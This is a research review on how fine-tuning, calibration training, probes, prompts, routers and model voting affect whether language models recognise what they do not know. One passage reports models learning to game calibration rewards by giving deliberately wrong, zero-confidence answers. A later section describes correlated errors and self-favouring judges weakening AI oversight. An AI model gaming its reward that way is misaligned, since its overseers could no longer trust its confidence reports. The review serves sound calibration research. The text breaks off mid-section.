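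General models are also overconfident on medical questions, so specialised models may get their overconfidence from the general models they are built on. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every general model it tested on medical images was overconfident, and that larger models were no less so. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) found overconfidence in both general and medical language models.

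Medical training doesn't reliably make a model better at medicine, either. In the same study, the specialist MediChat-LLaMA 3 scored 0.59 on a test of diagnosis, while the general Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.80. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but cautions that the models also differed in age, scale and overall capability. Most comparisons between published models have the same problem.

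### How fine-tuning removes "I don't know"

The evidence on abstention is better because the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) checked that two general models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, could decline to answer when they lacked the information. They then fine-tuned the models on new facts, drawn from recent news or from two collections about invented subjects, and asked them questions they had no way of answering.

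After ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, neither model declined any of these questions, whichever facts it had learned. After LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small number of added parameters, they declined between 0% and 15%. For example, the researchers asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on 21 April 2025. The original Llama model replied that it had no information. After LoRA training on unrelated facts, it answered "Ringo Starr's", although the correct answer was Pope Francis.

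*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) offers an explanation. When training examples contain facts that a model has rarely or never encountered, the model is trained to give answers it doesn't know. It learns the facts, but it also learns to answer when it lacks the knowledge. This is awkward for expert modules, which are often trained to add new knowledge.

However, Shen and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which models memorised small sets of facts almost perfectly rather than learning a whole specialty from varied material. A medical model whose training included some unanswerable questions might keep much more of its caution.

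Their own method shows that a model can learn new facts and stay cautious. It freezes most of the parameters and adds a second term to the loss:

loss = fine-tuning loss + γ × KL( original model ‖ new model )

The second term applies to copies of the training questions in which an invented name replaces the real subject. It penalises the new model for answering these copies differently from the original model, and γ sets the size of the penalty. With this method, the models learned nearly all the new facts and still declined 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions.

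The altered questions work much like near-domain inputs, since they share their wording with the training questions but concern something the model hasn't learned. A developer could write similar questions for a model specialised in computing by changing what kind of net a question is about, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Is the knowledge lost or just unused?

A fine-tuned model might bluff because it no longer recognises what it doesn't know, or because it recognises this but no longer acts on it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, argue for the second explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general knowledge questions, which made it much less willing to admit ignorance. When they then trained it on examples of admitting ignorance, it regained much of its former honesty after only 60 small updates, which seems too few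 for it to have relearned where its knowledge ends.

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity. Probes trained on the original model still worked well on the fine-tuned one without adjustment, so the fine-tuned model still held information about which questions were answerable, in much the same form.

The researchers next reset some of the parameters most involved in admitting ignorance to their original values, with a small correction so that they worked with the other parameters. They tried this on a version fine-tuned on medical exam questions. Before the reset, it declined unanswerable questions about 35 percentage points more often than answerable ones, averaged over five tests. Afterwards the gap was 46 points, and the model's medical accuracy hadn't fallen. But that accuracy was only about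 10%, far below expert level.

Shen and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their plots of internal activity, the original model clearly separated facts it knew from questions it couldn't answer, and fine-tuning removed the separation. The two findings may be compatible, because the plots show only a few main directions of the activity, whereas a probe can use all of them, and because the models had learned different things. Kim and Choi's experts with fixed early layers fit Shi and colleagues' account, since their general features were undamaged.

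If that account is right, specialising a model does less lasting harm than the model's behaviour suggests, and developers may be able to repair it with little effort. But the surviving signal may not cover the inputs that matter for expert modules. Shi and colleagues trained their probes on questions with false premises, which are often odd. A question about how much load a fishing net can bear is sensible, and a materials expert could answer it, so a probe that detects strange questions would probably not flag it.

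### Mixture-of-experts layers are a separate case

None of this applies directly to the subnetworks inside a standard mixture-of-experts model, which mostly handle patterns such as punctuation rather than subjects. Answers and confidence come from the whole model, which was trained on every field, not from any single subnetwork. If such a model answers a question about fishing nets as though it were about computers, the narrow training of one subnetwork is unlikely to be the reason.

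The argument fits better when developers train experts on separate subjects and then combine them, as in FlexOlmo or in Morrison and colleagues' system. The mathematics expert in that system got worse at tool use, the kind of loss Kumar and colleagues would predict, but we can't tell from its scores whether it also became less aware of its limits.

Kim and Choi tested what happens when overconfident experts are combined. A cat-and-fox expert and a dog-and-wolf expert may each do well on their own categories. Once they are joined, both classify every picture, and the cat-and-fox expert's answer can be chosen for a picture of a dog if that expert is overconfident. The table gives the accuracy of joined models on CIFAR-100. For the first two rows, the researchers trained a single network to imitate the separate experts. For the last row, they connected the experts without further training.

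| How the experts learned, and how they were joined | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Own images only, then imitation | 57.1% | 39.2% |
| From the general model, then imitation | 73.9% | 67.8% |
| From the general model, then direct connection | 79.0% | 72.2% |

The experts that had learned only from their own images combined badly, and adding more of them widened the gap. Kim and Choi suggest two possible causes, overconfidence and differences in the scale of the experts' raw scores. Like a router's weights, an expert's probabilities don't depend on the overall level of its scores, so training on probabilities alone can leave one expert with much higher scores than the others. A joined system will then favour that expert's answers too often. They therefore added a term to the loss that pulls each expert's raw scores towards the general model's.

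### Varying size and specialisation together

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, come closest to separating the effects of size and specialisation. They gave ten open models 1,810 questions from eleven medical specialties. The models included two general Llama models and two biomedical models built on Llama, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. To estimate each model's uncertainty, they sampled ten answers to every question and measured how much the answers varied.

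| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 8 billion | 58.3% | 0.806 | 4.8% |
| Biomedical, 8 billion | 66.6% | 0.781 | 3.0% |
| General, 70 billion | 78.4% | 0.873 | 4.0% |
| Biomedical, 70 billion | 69.9% | 0.856 | 9.3% |

The larger model of each type was better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. At both sizes, the biomedical model was slightly worse at this than the general one, by 0.025 at 8 billion parameters and 0.017 at 70 billion, so the loss that seemed to come from specialisation was similar at both sizes. Calibration was less consistent, as the smaller biomedical model was better calibrated than its general counterpart, while the larger one had more than twice its counterpart's calibration error.

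The larger biomedical model did better on another of their tests. The researchers used repeated sampling to build a set of possible answers to each question, aiming for sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The biomedical model's sets averaged 1.40 answers and contained the right one 90.1% of the time. The general model was more overconfident by this measure, since its sets averaged only 1.08 answers and contained the right one 85.5% of the time.

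These four models can't settle whether specialising weakens a model's sense of its limits. The biomedical models came from different developers and were built on Llama 3, while the general ones were Llama 3.1. The fall in accuracy between the two 70-billion-parameter models also suggests that they differ in more than medical focus. Every question was medical, so the study tested the specialists only inside their field.

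What one would like to know is whether specialisation costs a large model more or less than a small one. If R is how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones on near-domain inputs, after allowing for accuracy, the quantity is:

difference = [R(large specialist) − R(large general)] − [R(small specialist) − R(small general)]

A positive value would mean that larger models keep more of their self-knowledge when they specialise, as the hopeful view implies, and a negative value would support the pessimistic view. No study seems to have measured this value. Kim and Choi tested expert models outside their field, but only on images, and did not vary model size in the confidence test. Shen et al. and Shi et al. controlled the fine-tuning, but their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and their questions were unanswerable rather than from a neighbouring field. Testoni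 and Calixto tested models of two sizes, but without matched pairs or questions from outside medicine.

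## Can models be trained to know their limits, and does the training carry over to new domains?

If fine-tuning can remove a model's caution, other training may be able to add it. Several research teams have trained models to state their confidence accurately. The models improved a lot on the tasks they were trained on and less on other tasks. Most of these experiments used general models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none tested an expert module on near-domain inputs.

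### How ordinary post-training changes confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, earning a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that earned points more likely. Like right-or-wrong grading, this encourages guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says such training often erodes calibration, citing OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

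Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* that the damage depends on when one measures the model's confidence. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, each in a different way. One copy imitated correct solutions from a larger model, and another was rewarded based on whether its answers were right. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token, a method called distillation.

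The measure of confidence was how strongly the model favoured its top choices for the next token. The table's first column shows how well confidence before any reasoning separated the problems a model would solve from those it wouldn't. The other two columns compare the accuracy of the most common answer among all attempts with that of the most common answer among the most confident tenth.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident tenth |
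|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model tended to start out more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Its confidence after finishing was the most useful of the four. Distillation had the opposite effect, making the model more confident in its wrong attempts than in its right ones late in a solution.

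A developer who wants an expert model to reject unsuitable inputs before working on them should therefore be wary of confidence from a model trained this way. But the initial measure uses only the first token of the solution, so it may partly reflect how predictably a model begins its solutions. The study also covered only mathematics.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns:

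reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%.

If the model's actual chance of being right is p, its average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when the stated confidence q equals p, so the model earns the most when its stated confidence is accurate. The remaining reward, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

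Without the point for a right answer, a model could score better by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. Such an answer would lose nothing, whereas one with a 60% chance of being right would lose at least 0.24 points on average. The same problem arises if the point is kept but the confidence term counts for too much. If that term counts double, an answer with a 25% chance of being right averages −0.125 points at best, so a deliberately wrong one still scores better. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem, as RLCR's does, and shows that models can learn to cheat in this way on realistic datasets.

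Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on either mathematics or HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA training questions, leaving closely related text that lacked part of the answer. After answering, the model wrote what might be wrong with its answer and then stated its confidence. "Outside" in the table means the average over five or six other question collections, on topics including trivia, science and common sense.

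| Training | Accuracy, inside / outside | AUROC, inside / outside | Calibration error, inside / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 40% / 53% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 53% / 40% |
| HotpotQA: right-or-wrong reward | 63% / 54% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 37% / 46% |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62% / 56% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 3% / 21% |
| Mathematics: none | 56% / 48% | 0.56 / 0.53 | 39% / 45% |
| Mathematics: right-or-wrong reward | 73% / 53% | 0.47 / 0.52 | 26% / 49% |
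| Mathematics: RLCR | 73% / 51% | 0.67 / 0.60 | 10% / 25% |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy. The HotpotQA model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had the same calibration error as if it had claimed certainty on every question. Its AUROC was exactly at chance, so its stated confidence didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

On other tasks, the HotpotQA version of RLCR kept nearly all of its ability to rank answers, but its calibration error rose from 3% to 21%. The mathematics version kept less of its ranking ability, possibly because the altered HotpotQA questions taught the model to notice when a text on the right subject didn't contain the answer, a skill that applies more widely than checking a calculation. That would be encouraging for expert modules, because near-domain inputs also look relevant when they aren't. But the two versions were tested on different outside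 tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the HotpotQA version of RLCR to skip the analysis, its calibration error on other tasks rose only from 21% to 26%. Asking the ordinary model to write an analysis reduced its error only from 46% to 39%.

### A small model that judged its answers better than GPT-5

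Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, built on the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They first put a random target in each training prompt and based the penalty for wrong answers on it. The model learned to decline more often, but the target had little effect on how often it did, and it declined too much even when the target was zero.

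They then had the model state a confidence, q, instead. For every possible target, they calculated the model's score if it answered only when q reached that target, rescaling scores to keep the penalties finite. The average score over all targets is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the same as RLCR's reward, so penalising wrong answers at every level of risk amounts to rewarding accurate confidence.

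They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Their main measure, the gain from declining, is based on how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the model withholds answers below a confidence cut-off. They take the logarithm of that improvement and average it over all cut-offs.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Gain from declining |
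|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 29% | 0.715 | 63% | 0.084 |
| 4 billion, right-or-wrong reward | 36% | 0.786 | 56% | 0.101 |
| 4 billion, confidence reward | 40% | 0.902 | 18% | 0.802 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.706 | 16% | 0.207 |

(The paper's headline gain of 0.806 comes from a variant that states a confidence for each step of its solution.)

This is the best evidence that a model's knowledge of its limits can be separated from its capability. GPT-5 solved far more problems than the small model but was much worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be correct. The two trained versions of the small model differed in accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, so greater skill can't explain much of the rise in AUROC. The comparison with GPT-5 is less fair, because the small model had been trained to state its confidence on mathematics problems, whereas GPT-5 was only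 asked to do so.

Despite its larger gain, the small model also remains less reliable than GPT-5. Assuming natural logarithms, its ratio of right to wrong answers rises from about 0.7 to 1.5, while GPT-5's rises from 2.1 to 2.6.

Wu and colleagues then tested the small model on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.561 for the original model, although it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, slightly fewer than the original. This suggests that some skill at judging its own answers carried over from mathematics to a field it knew very little about. GPT-5 still scored much higher, at 0.838.

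Calibration carried over less well. The small model's calibration error fell from 82% to 46%, which the researchers compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. That is a weak standard, because Gemini answered 54.5% of the questions correctly and would have had about the same error if it had claimed certainty every time. The small model's error suggests that it reported about 50% confidence on average while being right 6% of the time.

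If the trained model declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%, it would still give 400 to 460 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with about 800 to 860 for the original model. Training on mathematics thus roughly halved the unflagged errors in an unrelated field, but the remaining error rate would make a medical or legal expert model unusable.

### Better judgment or just lower numbers

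*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of whether such training improves a model's judgment or just lowers its confidence. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics in several ways, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual.

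| Training on mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 34% | 47% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.73 | 0.64 | 32% | 52% |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.69 | 14% | 31% |
| Worked examples | 0.80 | 0.61 | 14% | 25% |
| Worked examples, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.71 | 9% | 18% |

The worked examples were the model's own answers with corrected confidence levels. Training on only these examples nearly halved the calibration error outside mathematics but made the ranking worse than it had been before. The model had learned to hedge on unfamiliar questions without learning which of its answers were wrong. Judged by calibration error alone, this training would appear to carry over better than RLCR.

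RLCR also improved the ranking outside mathematics, but only about a third as much as in mathematics. Results for other rewards were mixed. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) introduced DCPO, which scores the answer and the confidence separately, and reported better calibration in models with up to 14 billion parameters. In Wang and colleagues' test, DCPO's calibration error was 12% in mathematics but 32% elsewhere. Another method, C3RL, made the model slightly worse on both measures outside mathematics.

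Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the confidence levels that models report before this training starts. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of answers had a reported confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, so a model that almost never reports low confidence has little chance to be rewarded for it.

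The researchers designed the worked examples to fix this. If the model solved a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, for instance, they assigned 80% confidence to its right answers and 30% to its wrong ones. They used equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. With this preparation, all five reinforcement methods they tested improved on both measures, inside and outside mathematics.

Transfer seems easier between mathematics and programming, which both involve long solutions that a computer can check. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with RLCR on programming had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, almost the same as one trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics carried over to programming nearly as well in AUROC (0.79 against 0.82), but the calibration error was 23% instead of 8%. An operator could correct that error with some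 labelled programming tasks, because the model's confidence still ranked its answers well.

Fan and colleagues also averaged all the confidence scores a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the one it wrote. By this measure, a model trained only with a right-or-wrong reward ranked its answers about as well as one trained with RLCR (0.86 against 0.85 on mathematics, and 0.83 against 0.82 on programming). Much of the information about which answers were wrong was apparently already in the model, and calibration training mainly taught the model to express it. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuned models that had stopped admitting ignorance.

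Their own method, CREDO, reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, rather than asking for a written number, and trains that value directly. Its calibration advantage over the other methods on mathematics grew as model size increased from 1.7 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models may therefore benefit more from the right training, but the range of sizes is small, and the advantage could also have grown because the other methods did worse.

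Some of this work comes from companies that build large models, with ByteDance researchers on Wu's team and Alibaba researchers on Fan's. But experiments on small open models can't show why a released model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro declines more questions than its predecessor.

### Probes that predict errors

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and train a probe to predict its errors from its internal activity. This can work very well within one field. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model would solve new programming tasks before it had written any code. The probe's AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone.

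Probes often fail outside the field they were trained on. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on mathematics, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 on mathematics to 0.53 on other tasks. They also trained a separate model to judge the first model's answers. It reached 0.78 on mathematics, well above RLCR's 0.67, but only 0.55 on other tasks, below RLCR's 0.60. A developer who compared this second model with RLCR only on mathematics would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on other tasks.

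*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. A simple probe measures how far a model's internal activity lies along one direction. The directions that separate right answers from wrong ones were nearly at right angles for different tasks, so a probe for one task detects almost nothing about whether answers on another are right. The paper also cites earlier work in which probes carried over between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of fact, but not between very different ones.

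That distinction may help with boundary errors. Moving from a question about network load to one about a fishing net changes the subject but may not change the kind of task much, since both can call for recall and simple reasoning. Researchers could test with little effort whether a probe trained on questions about one subject would work on questions about the other.

Like P(IK), a probe may mostly reflect how difficult a question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that pass their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. Once the researchers accounted for difficulty, activity from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across different questions, but it still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

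Even a probe that ranks answers well may need recalibrating when errors become more or less common. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes that check whether answers agree with a source text. Their calibration held when about 35% of answers contained hallucinations but got worse at other rates, with calibration errors of up to 12% on individual tasks. Model size hardly affected how well the probes ranked answers, with AUROC varying by only 0.015 across a nearly fivefold range of sizes.

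### Asking for caution in the prompt

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than any of these methods and works on models whose internal activity is hidden. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence and told them that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and declining would earn 0.4. The prompt also listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. Whenever a model declined, the researchers asked for its best guess so that they could measure what share of its wrong answers it had withheld, and what share of its right ones.

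On PopQA, GPT-5 mini with I-CALM withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and 19.2% of its right ones, a gap of 44.4 percentage points. It was selective, but 35.5% of the answers it still gave were wrong. A simple cut-off on stated confidence, set to answer equally often, had a slightly larger gap of 48.2 points. I-CALM beat the cut-off by about 5 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by more than 20 on Llama 3 8B.

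The prompt did not make models weigh the payoffs sensibly. In a separate test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so that answering was worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they instead raised the reward for declining to 40 points, that share fell to 28.5%. Declining now always scored more than answering, yet the model still gave about two thirds of its correct answers. It seems to have responded to how attractive declining sounded rather than to the expected score.

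I-CALM helps a model choose which answers to give but can't supply missing knowledge. Zong and colleagues tested it only on short factual questions with one checkable answer. The effect of a prompt depends heavily on the model. Given a simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, while Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2%. A developer who replaces the model inside an expert module would therefore need to retest the prompt.

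## Do routers, other models and people catch the errors that experts miss?

An expert model that can't recognise its limits does less harm if another part of the system can. A router could withhold the question from the expert, a second model could give a different answer, or a person could reject the expert's answer. All three catch some errors, but routers have shown modest gains so far, more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and training can make wrong answers harder for people to spot.

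### Routers that have to choose an expert

A standard mixture-of-experts router can't report that no expert is suitable, because its weights show only how the experts compare with one another. The next step hides more information. As Saliencro, Desai and colleagues set out in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026), the router keeps a fixed number of experts, the set S, and rescales their weights pᵢ to add up to one:

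new weight of expert i = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈S pⱼ

Suppose the router spreads its weight evenly over 16 experts, giving each 6.25%, and keeps four. Those four held a quarter of the weight, but after rescaling they hold all of it, as if the other twelve had received none.

This is a design choice that developers can change. Srun and colleagues' router could send a query to a general service because they had built in a minimum score gap.

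Mars proposes three remedies but tests none of them. The first is to run several experts on the same input and treat conflicting answers as a sign that the input lies near a boundary. The experts should have similar routing scores, because otherwise the conflict may be noise. The other two penalise the router during training for being confident when an input is equally far from several experts' fields, or when every expert's score is below a threshold. The last penalty could let the router signal that no expert fits, because it depends on how high the scores are and not just on the differences between them.

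The second remedy is the training on near-domain questions described earlier. The third is a "meta-expert", a small classifier that would use the query or the candidate experts' answers to predict whether the system can handle the input. If not, the system could decline, ask for context or use a general model. Mars would prioritize this in medicine, law and finance, where a refusal does less harm than a confident mistake.

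The first remedy, comparing experts' answers, has the same weakness as voting. Mars argues in the same paper that votes among experts fail because shared vocabulary can mislead all of them in the same way. Two computing experts would probably give the same wrong answer about the fishing net, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. Comparison should work better on the question about network effects in a market, where an expert on computer networks and one on graph theory might give different wrong answers. The meta-expert needs labelled examples of gaps in the system's coverage, but developers can't label gaps they haven't thought of.

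Mars gives two criteria for success. Experts should disagree most often on the questions that human specialists identify as boundary cases, and a meta-expert should clearly outperform a simple cut-off based on the experts' own confidence.

### How much does disagreement reveal?

Drug research provides some related evidence on disagreement between experts. In *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction*, Badkul and Xie (2025) trained a mixture of experts to predict how strongly molecules bind to proteins, then tested it on molecules with unfamiliar core structures. They used the experts' disagreement to put a range around each prediction. The ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time but did so only 48% of the time.

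A further step, conformal prediction, raised the figure to 91% by using held-out examples to work out how much to widen the ranges. But it also reached 91% without the mixture's uncertainty signals, with ranges about as wide on average. Adding the signals made it easier to tell which predictions had the largest errors. Disagreement may therefore be more useful for deciding which answers to check first than for estimating how wrong they are.

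The gain in language models has been small. Saliencro and colleagues added 16 small experts to each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, CARE, uses more experts on a token when the router's weights are spread out or the chosen experts disagree. It also combines these two signals into a score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.651 for the spread of the router's weights alone and 0.640 for the model's highest output probability.

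Out of 1,000 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input, CARE ranks only 28 more pairs correctly than the output probability does, and it still ranks about a third of them wrong. It did not improve calibration. The "unfamiliar" inputs were harder or more ambiguous questions from the same fields, so the test did not cover questions from outside an expert's field, such as a fishing question sent to a computing expert.

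When uncertainty is high, CARE uses more experts rather than declining to answer. This raised accuracy on the harder questions from 50.3% to 53.1%, but adding experts helps little when none of them has the right knowledge.

### Routing by uncertainty

Another approach is to ask how uncertain each expert is compared with how uncertain it usually is. Toure, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models*, did this with 17 encoders, networks that turn a series of measurements into a representation that a forecasting model can use. They trained each encoder on one of four kinds of data, such as sound recordings or human motion. An encoder's weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so one can draw several sets of weights and measure how much the representation changes. The routing score is a ratio:

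r = uncertainty on the new data / uncertainty on the encoder's own training data

A ratio above 1 means the encoder's uncertainty is higher than it is on familiar data. The system picks the encoders with the lowest ratios and needs no labelled examples to do so. Toure and colleagues compared this with choosing encoders whose training data had similar statistics to the new data. Over seven new datasets, the share of true values that fell inside the system's 90% prediction ranges rose from 82.3% to 89.0%, and calibration error fell from 8.6% to 7.2%. The forecasts were only about 2% more accurate.

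The ratios were more useful for excluding unsuitable encoders than for finding the best ones. Four encoders drawn at random from the eight with the lowest ratios gave slightly better forecasts than the four with the lowest ratios. Four drawn at random from the whole collection did much worse.

Unlike a router's weights, these ratios could show that no expert fits, because all of them would be well above 1. The main version of the system loses this information because it always picks a fixed number of encoders and rescales their weights. Three encoders with ratios of 1 therefore get the same weights as three with ratios of 5. A cut-off on the ratio would preserve the information, although some encoders' uncertainty levels off as data become very unfamiliar. The system also routes whole datasets, which is easier than routing a single ambiguous question.

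*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) routes each question to one of five open language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including specialists in mathematics and code. A small "scout" model reads the question, and probes use its internal activity to predict whether each expert would answer correctly. For broader questions, the router uses the scout's token probabilities instead. The system was right on 67.8% of questions, compared with 65.0% for the best single signal and about 35% for random choice. A perfect router, which always picks an expert with the right answer if there is one, would have reached 82.7%.

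These figures separate the two causes of error that Mars distinguishes. Out of 1,000 questions, the system answered 678 correctly, chose the wrong expert on 149, and had no expert with the right answer on 173. Better routing could therefore have fixed fewer than half of the errors. For the rest, the system needed a way to decline to answer, which it lacked. The probes could have supported one because they estimate each expert's chance of success separately, so all five estimates can be low at once.

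Small general models were also better scouts than the specialists. Probes on the general models had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the mathematics model and 0.68 for the coding model. This fits the concern that specialising a model weakens its judgment of other fields, though the models differed in other ways too. Bharucha and Pandhare trained the probes on questions from the same four benchmarks they tested on, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the benchmark, which wouldn't help with an unforeseen kind of question.

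A simpler method compares the models' own confidence after calibrating it on held-out examples. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used this to combine two image classifiers, each about 82% accurate, and reached up to 90% accuracy. At 90%, both can have been wrong on at most 10% of the images, so each must have correctly classified many images that the other got wrong.

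They also had a small model pass images to a larger one when the small model's confidence fell in a range where the larger model had done much better. They scored this by the fraction of the accuracy gap between the two models that the system recovered, averaged over every possible share of images passed on. Passing images on at random scores 0.5.

| Images | Routing score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.80 |
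| Light fog | 0.77 |
| Heavy noise | 0.64 |
| Heavy blur | 0.60 |
| Heavy fog | 0.54 |

Hao and colleagues describe the scores under heavy distortion as well above chance, but this overstates the result for fog. The router lost nearly all its advantage on the images that least resembled those used for calibration. This matters for other systems that rely on calibrated confidence. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026), for example, describes a system that tries one model after another until an answer's calibrated probability of being right passes a threshold. Such a system could decline to answer when no model passes, but this would work only if the probabilities still indicated how likely an answer was to be right on misdirected inputs.

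### When a second model makes the same mistake

Developers can also ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three experts answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3e² × (1 − e) + e³

where e is each expert's error rate. With e = 0.1 this is 0.028, so the vote cuts the errors per 1,000 questions from 100 to 28. All three experts are wrong together on only one question.

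Now suppose that 80 of the 1,000 questions contain a word that misleads all three experts, and that each expert makes its other 20 mistakes independently. Each expert is still wrong 10% of the time, but the vote is wrong on about 81 questions. On 80 of those, all three experts give the same wrong answer, so a system that checks for disagreement would miss them too.

Independence doesn't help either if the experts are usually wrong. If each has only a 27% chance of being right, the majority is right just 18% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when the experts are right more often than not, which may no longer be true on near-domain inputs.

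Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance).

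More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. The equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to the first leaderboard implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and about 52% of the time if each is one standard deviation below. On the second leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added about 8 percentage points to the rate of shared errors, so expert modules built from the same general model may be especially poor at catching one another's errors.

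Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. In its simplest form, their measure of similarity is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% by chance. If they agree on 83%, their similarity is about 0.5, halfway between independent and identical. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and similarity still rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in post-trained models.

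Shared errors also distort how models grade other models. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks it as correct.

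These results don't quite establish that checks between models get worse as capability rises. A second model fails to catch an error only if it is also wrong and also gives the same answer:

share of errors missed = chance that the second model is also wrong × chance that it gives the same wrong answer

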